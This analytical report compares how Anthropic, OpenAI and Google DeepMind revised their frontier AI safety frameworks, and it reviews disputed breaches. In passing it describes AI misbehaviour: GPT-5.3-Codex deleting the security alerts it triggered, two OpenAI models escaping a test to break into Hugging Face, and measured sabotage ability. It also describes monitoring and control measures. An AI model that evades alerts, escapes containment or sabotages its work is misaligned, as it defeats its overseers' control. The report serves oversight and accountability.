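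Anthropic also removed a lower threshold for automated research without a changelog entry. Since version 2.1, the policy had included a separate threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain the most pressing risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out. The company published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy, and the current version has no threshold for entry-level research.

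Removing the threshold may lose little in practice, because Anthropic now treats misaligned AI in high-stakes settings as a separate danger and must discuss it in every Risk Report. But Anthropic removed the threshold just when its models might have been about to cross it, and readers can discover the removal only by comparing the two versions of the policy.

Anthropic's July 2026 entry is much better. It lists five changes and gives reasons for most of them, including the one that reduced how many employees see the full Risk Reports.

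### How much faster is twice as fast?

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic set its threshold for automated research at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1.

Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold increase in what the company calls effective scale. Progress has doubled only if effective scale grows about 81 times in one year, as much as it would in two normal years (9 × 9).

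Suppose AI made algorithms improve twice as fast, while computing power grew as usual. Algorithms would become nine times as efficient in a year and computing power would triple, for a combined 27-fold increase. That is a year and a half of normal progress in one year, which would not meet the threshold. Doubling researchers' productivity might achieve even less, because twice as much research effort does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

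On its policy page, Anthropic said that neither of the updates in version 3.1 significantly changed the policy's substance. The log was more candid, acknowledging "some substantive changes" to the threshold. Anthropic may always have intended the more demanding meaning, but the threshold now applies later than it would have under the less demanding reading of the original.

Under version 3.4, progress must now be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

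A speedup from AI doesn't count toward Anthropic's threshold if, say, a shortage of chips cancels it out. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then speeds up research further. Steady progress is not a sign of that, but people could still lose track of how their models are made if AI does most of the work at an ordinary pace. A model can also meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, but this criterion would not cover a company where AI did most of the research and people did the rest.

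### How Anthropic came to say it had met the threshold

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it had not met the threshold but was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. METR later found it plausible that models in use on 15 July, a week after Anthropic revised the definition, had already crossed the threshold. The timing looks bad, but Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

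Zinner also traced how Anthropic's wording changed in the filings for its share sale:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2026 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had already failed to notice one until afterwards, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

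Anthropic's policy lets it count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed, so it could make this determination even though it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. This is sensible, because a company that waited to confirm the acceleration with test scores would learn about it only after the research had happened.

Mowshowitz had predicted that if a model technically crossed a company's threshold but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Anthropic had revised this threshold twice in 2026, but in November it declared that it had met the revised version, which counts against the most cynical reading of the revisions. The declaration also partly answers Painter's worry because it provided an identifiable moment, although Anthropic made it in a securities filing and not in a separate announcement.

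### What did the determination trigger?

Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. Under version 3.4, they are modest:

| Rule | Did the determination trigger it? |
|---|---|
| Carry out the security, monitoring and alignment work planned for this threshold | Partly: Anthropic had already begun some of it |
| Discuss in the next Risk Report whether it has crossed the threshold and meets its own recommendations for the industry | Yes, by about February 2027 |
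| Get an external review of a heavily redacted Risk Report | Not until a report covers a model that crosses the threshold |
| Publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model used internally poses significantly greater risk | Apparently not, because the determination relied on future models |
| Delay development if Anthropic is clearly ahead | Only with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model |
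| Delay development to match more careful competitors | Only with strong evidence that all of them can show they have contained the risk |

The planned work includes what Anthropic calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. Anthropic would therefore at least monitor the insiders it left out of ASL-3 security in 2025. It also recommends that every developer at this threshold be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not do much to cause a catastrophe, but it does not promise to follow this recommendation alone.

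The old policy would probably have required more of Anthropic. Version 2.1 had a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerated progress, with its own required safeguards, and Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic might still have continued by using its exception for competitors or amending the policy, but either would have been a visible step. In November 2026, it could continue developing models without such a step.

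### Was the November delay required?

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next frontier model. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Models already on sale were not affected. Early reports differed on what had been delayed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported a delay of at least six weeks in training. Ortutay's account is more accurate about the main measure, but Anthropic also postponed some product launches (IANS, *Anthropic delays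 next AI model for safety work*, 2026), which may explain some of the confusion.

Anthropic said it would use the delay to its next Claude model to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of its models. It is moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). This wait matters for automated research because it gives staff time to find problems in a model before they let it help build its successor.

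The delay was almost certainly discretionary. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists Anthropic's measures under the heading "Voluntary Actions". He said no specific incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. Anthropic does not appear to have claimed that either situation in which it promises to delay had arisen. Since version 3.1, its policy has also stated explicitly that the company may pause when no rule requires it to.

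The determination may still have influenced the decision, which Amodei announced 20 days later, and outside pressure may have as well. The Center for AI Safety's statement had appeared 12 days earlier, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once Anthropic's closest ally. The public evidence does not show how much either mattered.

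The delay went further than some observers had expected. In October, Mowshowitz read the share sale filing to mean that, apart from letting in outside evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did, but a month later it slowed down alone. Nolan reported that its shares rose on the news, so investors did not seem to mind. This is weak evidence against the argument for version 3.0, because six weeks is short and a pause to build much stronger security could take far longer. But it suggests that Anthropic can be somewhat more cautious on its own than it promises to be.

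Amodei also called for a law that would block companies from training or deploying models above certain thresholds unless safety and security improved to match. Anthropic dropped a similar rule for itself in February. The two positions are consistent, because he fears that careless developers would take the lead if the rule bound only Anthropic. Until such a law passes, Anthropic decides for itself when a delay is long enough.

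Amodei said he could extend the current delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic does not appear to have published what would satisfy him. It could at least write the 14-day wait into its policy. The board would then have to approve any later cut to it, and Anthropic would have to record the change in its log.

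## How have OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed theirs?

OpenAI has rewritten its Preparedness Framework once, in April 2025, and added a second framework for regulators in May 2026. Google DeepMind has revised its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) three times. Both companies explained some of their changes and made others without comment.

### OpenAI's rewrite of April 2025

OpenAI labelled the first version of its framework, from December 2023, a beta. In version 2, it gave four reasons for replacing the beta after sixteen months: stronger models would need safeguards that took more planning, frequent releases called for automated tests, more companies were building frontier models, and OpenAI had learnt from experience. It also attached a log of twelve changes, which omits several differences between the two texts.

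| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | In OpenAI's log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | One of four tracked risks | Outside the framework | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked, together with biological and chemical ones | A "research category", which OpenAI studies but has no thresholds for | Yes |
| A model that can survive and copy itself in the wild | "Critical", so development stops unless safeguards lower the risk | A research category | The move, but not the lost rule |
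| Levels of risk | Low, medium, high and critical | High and Critical | Yes |
| When to test | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before deployment, and during development if forecasts justify it | No |
| Outside audits of test results | Promised, as often as the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it | No |
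| Safety drills | Recommended at least once a year | No promise | Yes |
| What the board receives | A monthly report, plus other documents without having to ask | What its safety committee asks for, plus "visibility into processes" | No |
| What staff can see | Reports and decisions, with redactions | A summary on request, with limits | No |
| Proposals to change the framework | Must include evidence for and against | The SAG reviews them | No |

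(Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.)

The most controversial removal was persuasion. In the beta, OpenAI set the critical level at a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI would have had to stop developing such a model until safeguards lowered the risk. In version 2, it argued that many of the dangers of persuasion need society-wide solutions, and that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI now relies on rules against political campaigning with its products and on investigations of influence operations.

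Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but did not think that excused OpenAI. He also pointed to the old critical threshold. His objection is stronger than OpenAI's argument, which holds for a model that writes good campaign leaflets, but a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything could plausibly cause harm on the scale OpenAI describes. OpenAI could have kept only the highest level for persuasion, or made it a research category as it did with nuclear weapons.

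OpenAI said it dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no operational part in its work. The beta framework did allow it to release only models that scored "medium" or below, but "below high" would have set the same limit.

The more important change is in how OpenAI decides that a dangerous model is safe enough to release. Under the beta, it would add safeguards and rerun the same tests, and the score had to fall to "medium". In version 2, OpenAI calls this approach "flawed", and the SAG instead judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The criticism is reasonable, since a biology test cannot show whether OpenAI would catch and ban a terrorist's account. But, as with the safety margin that Anthropic dropped, outsiders can check a test score more easily than the SAG's judgment.

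AI Lab Watch took a similar view in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It considered the new version clearly better, with a more sensible structure and much more about misaligned models inside OpenAI, but noted that the framework does not say how confident the company must be in its safeguards and so "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI also moved some of its thresholds, in both directions, and its log does not list these shifts individually:

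- **Cyberattacks.** A model used to be critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects". It now has to do so only in "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a model can reach this threshold sooner.
- **Biology.** The "high" level used to include helping an expert develop any new kind of threat. Version 2 covers this only at the Critical level, and only if the threat is highly dangerous.
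- **AI research.** A model used to be critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to halve the computing power needed. It now has to be a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep this up for several months.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of progress. OpenAI measures progress differently, but AI could apparently make its research three or four times faster without reaching the pace that defines its "Critical" threshold. OpenAI also has an earlier "High" threshold for research, which requires stronger security.

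OpenAI changed its biology threshold to compare the help a model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021, and this fixed baseline helps against drift.

### Promises that disappeared without comment

The most serious changes missing from OpenAI's log concern who receives information. Under the beta, the board received the Preparedness team's monthly report and saw the SAG's recommendations when they went to the chief executive. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can still demand reports, but a director now has to know what to ask for, which is difficult if the problem is a gradual change that nobody has pointed out.

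OpenAI had also promised to make reports and decisions visible inside the company, with redactions where necessary. Employees now have to request summaries, so an engineer comparing this year's decision with last year's would need to request both and might not see the full reasoning.

The beta also gave the Preparedness team specific duties, such as running the tests and looking for new kinds of risk. Version 2 doesn't mention the team, so OpenAI didn't have to amend the framework when it put different people in charge of different areas of risk in 2026, a change Constantin described. Under the beta, OpenAI would at least have had to check whether the new arrangement still fulfilled the team's duties.

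The lost rule on amendments was minor but well designed. Anyone who proposed a change had to summarise the evidence against it as well as for it, and the board received a copy of the case. This would have made it harder to present a looser rule as a technical improvement.

OpenAI may still do all of this in practice. In its log, it describes the new governance text only as a clarification. It also leaves out improvements, such as promises to investigate reports of noncompliance and to review the framework every year, so the omissions may reflect carelessness more than a wish to hide bad news. Still, a reader who trusted the log would not know that the new text drops the board's monthly report.

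### The first Critical model came before the next version

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it had no model with Critical capabilities and expected to update the framework before it had one. It does not appear to have published that update by early December 2026, although it released such a model in September.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced |
|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had Critical cyber capabilities |
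| 18 August | It would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical, and its safeguards were sufficient for release |
| 3 September | It was releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | It was working on a framework for safety documentation during training |

OpenAI's first announcement was *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that the company needed an approach that went beyond its current framework, because testing and training models with these capabilities internally had become riskier. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was already in progress. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which designated the model as Critical, still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

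OpenAI's practice seems to have become stricter while the text of its framework stayed the same. It paused one kind of training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It also began monitoring all reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false.

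These measures are substantial, but OpenAI described them in blog posts rather than in its framework, which leaves them unprotected against drift. If OpenAI decided next year that the monitoring costs too much and extended the 30-minute limit to three hours, it might not have to amend the framework or record the change.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It says OpenAI is working on "a framework to codify these practices", but does not say whether this will be a new version of the Preparedness Framework or a third document.

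### Why OpenAI has two frameworks

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal obligations. The document is OpenAI's official framework under California's SB 53 and a public summary of the longer framework it maintains under the EU code. SB 53 had already applied for almost five months, and neither of OpenAI's frameworks identifies the text OpenAI relied on during that time.

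For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, the upper tiers in OpenAI's newer framework repeat the older one's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. But the newer framework also covers smaller disasters, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage.

The Frontier Governance Framework also brings back a version of persuasion, thirteen months after OpenAI removed the subject from another framework. It is now called "harmful manipulation", which the EU code lists among the risks that signatories must assess. OpenAI has not set any capability tiers for it, so no particular level of persuasive ability would stop a launch. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

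In other respects, the older Preparedness Framework is stricter. It requires OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but that framework has no equally clear rule about stopping development.

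SB 53 binds OpenAI to the newer Frontier Governance Framework, because that is the one OpenAI uses to comply with the law. If OpenAI kept developing a Critical model without specifying those safeguards, it would violate the Preparedness Framework but not clearly the Frontier Governance Framework. California's attorney general might then have no case under that part of the law.

The two documents are not entirely separate. The Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how OpenAI decides on releases. The attorney general could argue that this reference makes the SAG's review part of the binding text. OpenAI could reply that it only told readers where to learn more. Nobody appears to have tested the question in court.

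There is a reasonable case for having two documents. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. If every ambitious promise exposed the company to a fine, its lawyers would probably advise it to make fewer. The framework also lets OpenAI try new rules without first working out how a court would read them.

OpenAI's strictest promise about dangerous models has the weakest legal force. Someone who reads both the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework might also assume that the law backs everything in them. OpenAI could avoid much of the problem by listing, in the Frontier Governance Framework, the Preparedness Framework rules it accepts as binding, starting with the halt on developing Critical models.

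OpenAI does not appear to have amended the Frontier Governance Framework since May. It has promised to assess the framework at least once every 12 months from the date California's law took effect, so the first assessment is due by about 1 January 2027.

### Google DeepMind's four versions

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It has mostly added subjects to its framework, but it has also made the rules on when to test and when to stop more flexible.

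| Version | Main additions | What became weaker or less specific |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research | |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Deceptive alignment, meaning a model that deceives people to escape their control | No separate thresholds for autonomy; no fixed testing schedule |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | Harmful manipulation; more detail on assessing risk | Misalignment thresholds have no explicit standard for acceptable risk |
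| 3.1 (April 2026) | Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains; stronger security against misuse; a governance section | Governance section names no body |

In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test its models each time effective compute had grown sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. In version 2.0 it promised only to test its most powerful models regularly. OpenAI dropped its numerical trigger two months later. Fixed schedules can waste effort on models that have barely changed, but they make a late test easy to spot, as Anthropic's three-day delay showed.

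Since version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind has tied its full risk assessment mainly to a new model's first external release. This guarantees an assessment before the public gets access, but does less to address dangers that arise while the company is still using the model internally.

Google DeepMind also softened its rule on stopping. In version 1.0, it wrote that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, it would put deployment or development on hold, or add other protocols to keep the model from becoming dangerous without those safeguards. In version 2.0, it listed a hold among the measures its response plan "may involve". The practical difference may be small, because version 1.0 already allowed an alternative to stopping, but version 2.0 rules out almost nothing.

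In the same version, Google DeepMind (2025) described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This condition was broader than OpenAI's clause on rival releases, because it could apply to the whole framework and did not require a public notice. The concern was fair, since tight security at one company gives little protection if thieves can steal a similar model elsewhere. But the public can't rely much on a commitment that might lapse whenever competitors fail to match it. The current version allows comparisons with other developers in specific decisions on misuse and security.

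Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) drew attention to version 2.0's new techniques for dealing with models that might trick people into giving up control. Google DeepMind has since had trouble turning this concern into firm rules. In version 3.0, it called its misalignment thresholds exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and gave them no explicit criteria for acceptable risk. In version 3.1, it merged misalignment with machine learning research. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged that version an improvement overall, mainly because of the tracked levels and the stronger security standard.

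OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on persuasion. OpenAI removed it from its framework in April 2025, arguing that the risk did not meet its criteria. Google DeepMind, looking at similar models, thought it could define a dangerous level and added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

Google DeepMind's governance text became longer in version 3.1 without becoming more informative. Version 2.0 gave examples of the councils that would approve response plans and made the company's AGI Safety Council responsible for reviewing how staff applied the framework. The governance section in version 3.1 names no council. Google DeepMind revises the framework about every eight months, so it could easily keep the names up to date even if it renamed or replaced its councils.

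### How easily can outsiders find the changes?

Google DeepMind lists all four versions of its safety framework on one page with their dates, so anyone can compare them. OpenAI does not appear to keep a similar list for the Preparedness Framework, although other sites, including AGORA, hold copies of the beta.

OpenAI explains more about its changes. As well as the log, it published a post about version 2, and it gave reasons for its most controversial decisions, including the removal of persuasion. In a post about version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its thresholds to identify the threats that need the strictest governance and safeguards. "Sharpened" could mean that the thresholds became clearer, harder to reach, or both.

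For version 3.1, Google DeepMind added a passage about the tracked levels to its post from the previous September. The new version was public from the start, but people who had already read the post had no reason to return to it, and a journalist or researcher who followed only new announcements could easily have missed the update.

Neither company appears to have published a redline of any version, whereas Anthropic has done so for several of its smaller revisions. For a full rewrite such as OpenAI's in 2025, a two-column list of old promises and their replacements would have been easier to read than a redline. It would also have shown what, if anything, replaced the board's monthly report.

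## What happened when companies were said to have broken their own frameworks?

Companies have admitted departing from their safety rules, or faced specific accusations of breaking them, in at least six publicly known cases since 2024. Anthropic disclosed two of these. Outsiders raised the other four, and the companies have not conceded a breach in any of them. No regulator appears to have penalised a company in any of the six.

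### Anthropic's late tests

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted four shortfalls from the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Three were the tests that finished three days late, the missing test techniques and the missing safety margin. The fourth was that Anthropic had tested for autonomy using different tasks from the placeholders specified in the policy, without amending the policy. Anthropic thought the new tests were better and the policy was ambiguous about whether it had to change the text first.

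Nobody outside the company seems to have noticed any of this beforehand, and they probably couldn't have, because they didn't know when the tests finished or how staff ran them.

Anthropic addressed only one of the four shortfalls mainly by changing its practice, when it began to keep track of techniques missing from its tests. It addressed the other three by changing the framework's text, for example by doubling the interval between tests. Each change may have been sensible, but a company that responds to most breaches by rewriting the rule will have a good compliance record whatever it does.

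Anthropic found the shortfalls in its own review while preparing a new version of the policy. None of the five provisions clearly revealed them. Anthropic now promises to review its implementation of the policy regularly, but it has not promised to publish the results.

### The biology filters that were off for eleven months

Anthropic's second admission was much more serious. The company pays people, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any of these conversations. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges.

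The cause was a flag meant for internal use. According to The Next Web, it switched off the blocking and the logging that would have passed suspicious conversations to reviewers. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the contractors, and many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat models. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors.

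This looks like a breach of Anthropic's policy, though the company does not appear to have called it one. Since October 2024, the policy had allowed lighter safeguards for internal use, safety testing and "sufficiently trusted users" if the company combined access controls with monitoring. In this case, the access controls were weak and the monitoring was off. Anthropic could argue that the contractors counted as trusted, but its own description of the vetting makes that difficult.

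It is unclear how Anthropic discovered the gap. An outside tip in the same month about a different, smaller problem on the same platforms may have helped. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic contained this problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

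To find out whether anyone had exploited the missing filters, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people tried to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the other 62, plus a random sample of 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, although it depends on the model having correctly identified dangerous conversations.

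Anthropic also corrected its previous Risk Report. In February it had rated the risk as "very low" without considering the contractor platforms, and it now thinks the rating should have been "low".

The duty to report changes in safeguards was useful here because it gave Anthropic a reason to compare what it had claimed in February with what had actually been running. But it did not help Anthropic find the gap, and it allowed the company to wait about four months before telling the public. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for revealing a lot in the August report that it did not have to disclose. That is true of much of the report but probably not of this gap, because a filter missing from 133 million exchanges is surely a noteworthy change that the policy required Anthropic to report.

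If staff had sent a few known dangerous requests through every route to the models each week, they would probably have noticed within days that one route had no filter. No approval procedure could have prevented the mistake, because nobody had decided to loosen a safeguard.

Anthropic thinks the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems exist elsewhere, and the same report contains some support for that. Anthropic had believed that it had removed almost all sources of training pressure on a model's written reasoning, but it found the problem again in about 5% of training episodes for Mythos Preview.

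### Was Claude Mythos Preview "publicly deployed"?

The dispute over Mythos Preview was about when Anthropic had to publish a risk analysis. The company began using the model on the day version 3.0 of its policy took effect:

- **24 February 2026:** Version 3.0 takes effect, and staff start to use an early version of Mythos Preview.
- **The following weeks:** A small group of outside partners gets access.
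- **2 April:** Version 3.1 takes effect.
- **7 April:** Anthropic announces the model and publishes its risk analysis.

Under version 3.0 of its safety framework, Anthropic had to publish a discussion of the risks when it "publicly deploy[ed]" a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. Outside readers argued that giving partners early access had already triggered this rule, so the discussion was weeks late.

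Anthropic did not define "publicly deploy". In ordinary English, a model is publicly deployed if the public can use it, and the public could not use Mythos Preview even after the announcement. On that reading, the rule never applied, and Anthropic published more than it had to.

But that defence does not fit what Anthropic wrote at the time. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model cited this rule when explaining the company's decision process, although Anthropic was offering the model only to selected partners. If limited access counted as a public deployment on 7 April, it is hard to see why it did not in March.

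A separate rule required Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic published its analysis of Mythos Preview 42 days after staff started using the model. However, the policy set no deadline for making the determination, so Anthropic published on time if it made the determination on or after 8 March.

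Anthropic may also never have reached that conclusion. It rated the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Critics could call any clear increase significant, but Anthropic could reply that a very low risk is not significant even if it has risen.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the accusation publicly, so the case remains unresolved. It has since reworded both rules. Under version 3.4, it compares a new model with every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, including in system cards, not just those in the last Risk Report. The internal rule now covers misalignment and automated research but no longer biological weapons. Anthropic still does not appear to have resolved the two ambiguities behind the dispute, which are what "publicly deploy" means and how soon it must decide whether an internal model is risky enough to count.

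The delay probably did little harm. Anthropic took some precautions that its policy did not require. For the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. It also decided against general release because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. But the case is a poor sign for the provisions against drift. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) may have ruled on the wording, and the yearly outside audit should cover this kind of procedural question. Anthropic does not appear to have published a ruling or an audit, though. It could settle the matter for future models by counting any access outside the company as public and by making its determination before internal use.

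### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* on 5 February 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but could not rule this out, so it applied the associated safeguards as a precaution.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of applying only some of the safeguards that its Preparedness Framework requires at this capability level. The framework calls for protection against misuse by people and against misalignment, meaning that the model itself might act against its developers, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging safety research. To address misuse, OpenAI had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, tracked risky accounts and made some users verify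 their identity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put the required safeguards against misalignment in place before release.

OpenAI replied that its framework did not require the extra safeguards in this case because they apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

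Even on OpenAI's reading, whether it broke its framework depends on how autonomous the model was. OpenAI said that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in substitute tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), had confirmed this. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

The evidence in the system card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, while its predecessor completed 8, and OpenAI itself wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one attack, the model found a key in a log and used it to delete the alerts it had set off. But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of longer, multi-stage attacks, which supports OpenAI's view.

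The disputed safeguards also had a real purpose. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotage than earlier models when told to attempt it, averaging 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. It rarely acted deceptively without such instructions. Apollo warned that the improvement might weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on a model being unable to do harm.

OpenAI treated uncertainty inconsistently. It assumed that the model had a dangerous level of hacking ability because it could not rule this out, but it assumed that the model lacked autonomy even though it could not measure autonomy properly. The second assumption meant that the company did not have to apply a further set of safeguards. OpenAI may have had good evidence that it did not publish, but a cautious company would have handled both uncertainties in the same way.

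How OpenAI clarified the rule matters as much as whether its interpretation was right. If the safeguards had always depended on autonomy, OpenAI could have amended the framework to make that clear, and the change would have gone through the SAG and appeared in the log. Instead, it explained the rule in a document about one model. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

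This may have been the first accusation under California's SB 53. OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public action appears to have followed by early December 2026. A prosecutor would have to establish which text bound OpenAI in February, before it published its Frontier Governance Framework.

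### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally describes a model's tests and limits. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that the company had already tested the model for safety, and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April and added more detail later that month.

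In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the promises it made at the Seoul summit. The signatories objected that anyone could use the model, even though Google called it experimental. Google told TIME that it was keeping its commitments. It had given Britain's AI Security Institute access to the model only after releasing it.

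Whether this was a breach depends on the promise. At Seoul, Google promised to be open about how it carried out its commitments and to explain what part outsiders, including governments, played in assessing risk. Those promises had no deadline, so a report three weeks late did not clearly break them. Google DeepMind's own framework does not appear to include a publication date either. A delay is harder to reconcile with the firmer promise Google made to the White House in 2023, which was to publish reports on all significant new public models.

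The case remains disputed, and Google was not sanctioned. The five provisions played little part, since the complaint came from journalists, campaigners and legislators. Google's practice has since improved, as it published a detailed safety report on Gemini 4 Argon in the month it released the model. California's reporting rule for new frontier models also makes it harder for Google to treat a public release as an experiment.

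### Did OpenAI keep developing a Critical model?

A sixth case arose in July 2026, after two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had promised to stop developing any model with "Critical" cyber capability until it had specified suitable safeguards. Nolan (2026) quoted several experts who thought at least one of the models had reached that level.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it meets either of two criteria. The first is finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. The second is planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models plainly qualified, but accepted that the flaws they used might not have been severe enough for the first criterion. The second does not depend on severity,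 but it remains open whether Hugging Face counts as well defended and whether the strategy was new.

OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, overseen by its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and would publish what it learned. It later paused and delayed some training, which was part of what a Critical finding would have required, but it apparently has not said publicly whether the rule applied in July, so the case remains unresolved.

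The incident is also relevant to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had said misalignment safeguards were unnecessary without long-range autonomy. Johnston pointed out that the models that attacked Hugging Face had operated on their own for days, and asked where the safeguards were now.

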